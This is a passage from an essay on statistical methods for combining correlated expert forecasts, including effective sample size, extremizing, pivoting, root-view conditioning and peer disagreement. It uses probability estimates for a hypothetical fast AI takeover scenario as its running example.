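Geometric averaging has its own problem, because the result depends on how the chair lists the possible outcomes. When applied to each outcome separately, the geometric mean of odds gives 4.9% for "all three beliefs are true", 4.9% for "none is" and 27% for "only some are". One of these must be true, but they add up to only 37%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* makes the same objection with a milder example, in which three exclusive possibilities add up to 97.5%.

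The version in Dietrich and List avoids this by combining opinions on a complete list of outcomes and then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. But the whole scenario gets 8.3% with the three outcomes above and 12.5% with all eight combinations of the beliefs, so the chair would need a reason to prefer one list over another.

Several commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reply that averaging the odds has predicted events better than averaging probabilities on Metaculus, a forecasting website. This is a good reason to average odds for single yes-or-no questions of the kind people have already scored. It is a much weaker reason to do so for a scenario with three linked parts, whose outcome nobody can check yet.

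### Correlation cannot correct the averages

The covariance shows how to combine the panel's answers, but not whether those answers are right. Suppose the believers overestimated the probability of each belief, and 0.5 would be more accurate than 0.9. The averages then fall to 0.3, and multiplying them gives 2.7%, while averaging the panelists' own results gives 6.3%. The link still more than doubles the probability of the scenario, but 6.3% is about half of the 12.5% that the original panel got by ignoring the link.

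Both groups can also err in the same direction, as experts and superforecasters did when they underestimated AI progress in the 2022 tournament. Calculating the joint probability carefully would not have revealed the error.

There is also a limit to how much a link can add, because the whole scenario can never be more likely than its least likely part. If a panel averages 50% on each belief, its average for all three together cannot exceed 50%. If it averages only 5% on a decisive strike, that limit falls to 5%, however closely its members' opinions are correlated.

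Nobody has measured the covariance for the three real beliefs, so the 0.9 and 0.1 only illustrate how large the effect could be. A forecasting group could avoid guessing it by asking each member for the probability of the whole scenario and of each part. If it published every member's answers, readers could see how much of the total comes from people who give high probabilities to all three.

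## How to combine forecasts from people who share a view

An average of many forecasts is usually better than a typical single one because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. People who share a view also share some of its mistakes, and a simple formula can estimate how much less useful this makes their average.

### What a hundred like-minded forecasters are worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that sources whose errors go together are worth only a smaller number of independent sources. In the simplest case, all *n* forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have the same correlation, *ρ*. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give Clemen and Winkler's formula for this case:

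effective number of forecasters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 ÷ 30.7, or about 3.3.

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging ten of their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging 2.7 independent ones. This is because 30% of the variance in each person's error is common to everyone, and averaging shrinks only the other 70%. Even a million such forecasts are equivalent to just 3.3 independent ones.

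Real correlations can be higher. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine estimated its yearly sales of advertising pages, with an average correlation of 0.60 between their answers. Other studies found 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling. If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, a hundred forecasters provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. However, these studies measured correlations between answers, which can overstate the correlation between errors, since two good doctors often agree because both are right. Nobody can measure errors directly until the outcome is known, so nobody can do this for forecasts of a takeover scenario.

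The formula also implies that an outsider can deserve far more weight than a plain average gives. Suppose someone whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's joins the hundred. A plain average gives the newcomer about 1% of the weight. But the hundred are equivalent to only 3.3 independent forecasters, so the most accurate weighted average would give the newcomer 1 ÷ 4.3, or about 23%.

Using AI models instead of people would not avoid the problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that different language models make correlated errors, and that the correlations are higher among more capable models.

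### Pushing an average away from 50%

Forecasters often "extremize" an average, which means moving it closer to 0% or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, did this by raising the odds to a power:

new odds = (old odds)^*a*

If *a* is 2.5, an average of 60%, or odds of 1.5, becomes odds of about 2.8, or 73%.

Baron and colleagues tried the method on forecasts by nearly 2,000 people about international events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The best value of *a* was 2.43 for people who rated themselves as more expert on a question and 3.08 for the rest. On a scale where lower scores are better, extremizing improved the average score from 0.187 to 0.148 for the first group and from 0.196 to 0.139 for the second. These gains are large, though they somewhat overstate the method's benefit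 because the researchers chose each value of *a* to fit the same questions they scored.

They give two reasons why it works. One is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 99%, a mistake can raise someone's estimate by only one point but can lower it by many, so mistakes pull the average toward the middle. The other is that sensible people give less extreme estimates when they know they are missing information. If every member of a panel says 60%, each for a different reason, someone who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than any of them.

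That second reason fails if everyone has the same information. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) gives an example with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it. A forecaster who sees it land heads should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. If two forecasters saw the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin, and both landed heads, it is 4/5. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so the chair of a panel can't tell from them alone how far to extremize.

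Believers in the compact view who learned it from the same few writers are like people who all saw the same coin flip. Suppose ten of them each give the fast takeover scenario 72.9%, the believers' figure from the earlier example. Extremizing with *a* = 2.5 raises this to 92%, although the group has no more evidence than one of its members. On a mixed panel, extremizing can raise or lower the average, depending on the share of believers. If nine-tenths of the members are believers and the rest are doubters, who say 0.1%, the average is 66%, and extremizing raises it to 83%. If the panel is evenly split, the average is 36.5%, and extremizing lowers it to 20%.

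A defender of extremizing could answer that believers and doubters use different evidence. Satopää and colleagues treat two people as having different information even if they read the same articles but paid attention to different parts. Doubters who rely on economic history and believers who rely on theories of intelligence could fit that description. This is a fair argument for combining the two groups' evidence, but not for extremizing within either group. The theory also assumes that forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Nobody has shown this for forecasts of an AI takeover.

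Discussion further weakens the case for extremizing. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) reports Tetlock and Gardner's finding that extremizing does little for teams of superforecasters who share information well, and notes that when people share information, the average can even need to be made less extreme. The skeptics and concerned experts who exchanged arguments for eight weeks in 2023 had little left to tell one another, so an average of their final forecasts would probably need little extremizing.

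### Asking people what the others will say

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed a method called pivoting to detect how much private information a crowd has. Each person gives their own estimate and a guess at the average of everyone else's.

Suppose a jar holds 60 coins, and everyone in a large crowd has seen a photograph that suggests 40. Half of the crowd have also handled the jar, and what they felt suggests 60 on average. They trust the photograph and their hands equally, so they say 50 on average. The others say 40, so the crowd's average is 45. When the organizer asks what other people will say, those who saw only the photograph predict 40. Those who handled the jar predict 42.5 on average, so the crowd's average prediction is 41.25.

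The crowd's average answer is 3.75 higher than the crowd expected, and this gap reflects what some members know and others don't. The simplest version of pivoting adds the gap to the average once, which gives 48.75. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for adding it twice, which gives 52.5. An organizer who knew how many people had handled the jar, and how much weight they gave to what they felt, would add it four times and get exactly 60.

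Rilling compared the methods on data from twelve experiments on topics such as calories, grocery prices and basketball games. Adding the gap twice beat the plain average in all twelve. It reduced the error by 27% when each informed person had separate evidence, but by only 8%, too little to rule out chance, in an experiment where the informed people had all seen the same extra evidence. A camp that shares one insight is more like the group that saw the same evidence.

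Pivoting may not change the forecast of a panel of believers and doubters. If everyone already knows what the others think, their average guess of the panel's average forecast is correct, and there is no gap to add. Pivoting could also mislead. Suppose an evenly split panel averages 36.5% and the believers know this, but the doubters rarely meet a believer and guess that the average is 10%. The average guess is then about 23%, and even the simplest version of pivoting raises the forecast to 50%. The forecast would rise because the believers know more about the panel's opinions, which doesn't make them better informed about AI.

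### Forecasting the root view first

Another approach is to estimate the probability of the compact view separately and then ask what would follow if it were true or false:

P(scenario) = P(compact) × P(scenario if compact) + P(not compact) × P(scenario if not compact)

If the compact view has a 20% chance of being true, and the two conditional probabilities are the earlier example's 0.729 and 0.001, this gives

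0.2 × 0.729 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 14.7%

If nine-tenths of a panel are believers, the plain average of its forecasts is 66%. The formula gives the same answer if the compact view has a 90% chance of being true. So a plain average in effect uses the share of believers on the panel as the probability that they are right, and an organizer could raise the combined forecast by inviting more believers.

The compact view is also easier to investigate than a takeover. Neuroscientists and engineers with no opinion about takeovers can judge how simple the brain's learning method is, or how far skills carry over between fields. Forecasters can then use new evidence about intelligence to update the forecast for the whole scenario in a predictable way.

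"Is intelligence compact?" is too vague a question to score forecasts on. A more precise version would use a test in which a developer leaves one field out of a model's training. Forecasters could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2029, a new training method will raise scores in the omitted field at least half as much as in the fields included in training.

The answer to a precise question like this is only partial evidence about the view behind it, but it could still change the forecast a lot. Suppose the test has an 80% chance of a positive result if the compact view is true and a 30% chance if it is false. A positive result would raise the probability of the compact view from 20% to 40% and that of the scenario from 14.7% to 29%. A negative result would lower the scenario's probability to 5%.

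Both camps also have to estimate how likely the scenario is if the compact view is true and how likely it is if the view is false. A believer's overall probability differs from their probability given the compact view, unless they are certain of that view. For example, if they are 90% sure of the view, give the scenario 72.9% overall, and think it nearly impossible if the view is false, they must put it at about 81% if the view is true.

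Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a reason to ask for conditional answers. Suppose a weather forecaster says the chance of rain is 5%, but you have secretly been seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt the 5%, but you can adopt the chance the forecaster would give after learning about the seeding. Similarly, a chair who doubts the compact view can still rely on Byrnes's or Yudkowsky's forecast of what would happen if it were true, because they have thought about that case more than most people.

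The answers would also show whether the root view is what divides the camps. If doubters agree that the scenario would be about 73% likely in a world with compact intelligence, the camps disagree about intelligence. If doubters put it at only 20% in that world, perhaps because they expect rivals to copy the method, the camps also disagree about power or secrecy. Averaging the doubters' 20% with the believers' 72.9% would lower the forecast for the whole scenario from 14.7% to 9%.

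Dividing the world into only two cases creates another problem, because it leaves out people who think that intelligence has many parts but still expect an explosion. Suppose the compact view keeps its 20%, and the remaining 80% divides equally between a world where millions of AI researchers cause a software intelligence explosion and one where progress stays slow. In the explosion case, suppose a fast takeoff is 90% likely, and a single winner and a decisive strike are each 40% likely. All three together then have a probability of 14.4%, and the forecast becomes

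0.2 × 0.729 + 0.4 × 0.144 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 20%

The extra case has a much larger effect on the forecast for a fast takeoff alone, raising it from 26% to 58%. A model with only two camps could therefore give a tolerable estimate for the whole scenario but badly mislead a government that wanted to know how fast AI would move.

The order of the questions can also determine the answer, as it did for the three judges in the contract case. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) notes that this can happen in any group of three or more, so the chair of a forecasting panel should choose the method before seeing anyone's numbers.

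### Whether the camps should treat each other as equals

A chair without strong views can treat both camps alike, but a believer or a doubter has to decide how much the other camp's disagreement should change their mind. Elga argues that they should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own, where a peer is someone they consider just as likely to be right as they are if the two disagree.

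Elga imagines two friends who watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. Suppose that each time they disagree, one of them is 70% confident of having seen the finish correctly. After many races, this friend would be almost certain of being the better judge, with only the disagreements as evidence. Elga considers that absurd and concludes that each friend should have given the other's judgment equal weight from the start.

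Elga thinks this rule doesn't require people to suspend judgment about nearly everything controversial, even though it seems to. He argues that people who disagree about one controversial issue often disagree about many related ones. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related issues, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable about abortion as she is herself, and the rule doesn't require her to give Beth's view equal weight.

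One objection is that Ann assumes she is right about the related issues, when she could instead treat the whole group as one large disagreement and ask who is more likely to be right about it. Elga answers that she would then have to set aside so much of her moral and political outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth's judgment, and the rule would give no answer. If they disagreed only about abortion and a few closely connected questions, Ann might well have to consider Beth a peer, and then she should change her mind considerably.

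A believer in a fast takeover could reason, like Ann, that because Hanson seems wrong about takeoff speed and a decisive strike, he shouldn't be trusted on whether there will be a single winner. But if all of Hanson's conclusions come from his view of intelligence, he has made at most one large mistake. The believer has reason to discount him once for that mistake, but not again for each conclusion that follows from it.

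The two camps also have more in common than Ann and Beth do. They mostly accept the same facts about chips and training costs, and they can compare their records on questions already settled. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to people's long-term beliefs, so neither camp can dismiss the other by citing a better record. On Elga's account, this gives both camps a reason to move toward each other's views.

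Believers and doubters disagree about what good judgment looks like, such as how far to trust long theoretical arguments, so neither camp has a fully neutral way to assess the other. Ann has the same difficulty, since her opinion about which abilities make someone good at ethics is part of her ethical outlook. But the two camps agree on enough that a believer at 73% and a doubter at 0.1% should both be uncomfortable with how little the other's opinion has moved them.

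Elga's rule is awkward to apply when people share a view because, as he points out, the people we consider peers tend to agree with us already. He says that if 99 peers have independently considered a question, their opinion should swamp ours. But a committed believer's peers are mostly other believers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, all 99 count as about 3.3 independent people, so their agreement should add much less confidence than their number suggests. The most useful critic for such a believer may be someone who accepts the compact view but rejects one of its supposed consequences, because the believer would find it hard to dismiss that critic as wrong about intelligence.

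### Weighting a divided panel

The table shows the probabilities that several methods of combining forecasts give for the fast takeover scenario on two panels of 100 people. Every believer puts the probability at 72.9% and every doubter puts it at 0.1%.

| Method | 90 believers, 10 doubters | 50 believers, 50 doubters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each person | 66% | 36.5% |
| Equal weight for each camp | 36.5% | 36.5% |
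| Weight by track record, if each doubter's record earns three times a believer's weight | 55% | 18% |
| Root view first, with a 20% chance for the compact view | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| No pooling | 72.9% and 0.1% | 72.9% and 0.1% |

Giving each person's forecast equal weight is simple and prevents the chair from favoring anyone after seeing the answers. Palley (2016), in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, notes that equal weighting is the best method when forecasters draw on independent sources of the same kind. Members of a camp do not draw on independent sources. In the table, the forecast nearly doubles when the organizer invites 40 more believers and 40 fewer doubters, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

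Giving each camp equal weight removes that effect, and the formula for the effective number of forecasters gives this approach some support. If errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each camp and none between camps, 90 believers are worth 3.2 independent forecasters and 10 doubters are worth 2.7. The believers should then get about 55% of the weight rather than 90%, which makes the combined forecast 40%.

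However, somebody has to decide what counts as a camp. If the chair separates doubters who reject a fast takeoff from doubters who reject a decisive strike, there are three camps, and the forecast falls from 36.5% to 24%. People with mixed positions fit none of them. A small group of cranks could also demand as much weight as any other camp by calling itself one.

Weighting by track record gives more weight to people who have been right, which neither kind of equal weight does. But the available records don't cover the questions that matter for this scenario. Someone can be excellent at forecasting next year's test scores and have no special insight into whether a superintelligence could defeat every rival. Shared views also make good records less informative. If 50 people all correctly predicted rapid progress because they held the same theory, the chair has seen one theory succeed, which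 is weaker evidence of good judgment than 50 separate successes would be.

Publishing the two camps' forecasts separately avoids all of these choices and preserves information that an average hides. An average of 36.5% could mean that everyone is unsure, or that half the panel expects a takeover and the other half thinks it almost impossible. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing a takeover cannot act on both forecasts. Its officials will combine them informally or choose the camp they already liked, and outsiders won't be able to check how they did it.

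The best compromise is probably to publish each camp's forecasts along with its probability for the compact view and its answers to both conditional questions. Officials could then use and disclose their own probability for the compact view. The problem of combining opinions would remain, because officials would still have to get that probability from somewhere, and the scientists they ask may share training and assumptions too. But this approach would show how much the forecast depends on that probability. With the two-case formula and the same conditional answers, an official who gives the compact view 5% gets a forecast of 3.7% for the whole scenario, and one who gives it 50% gets 36.5%.
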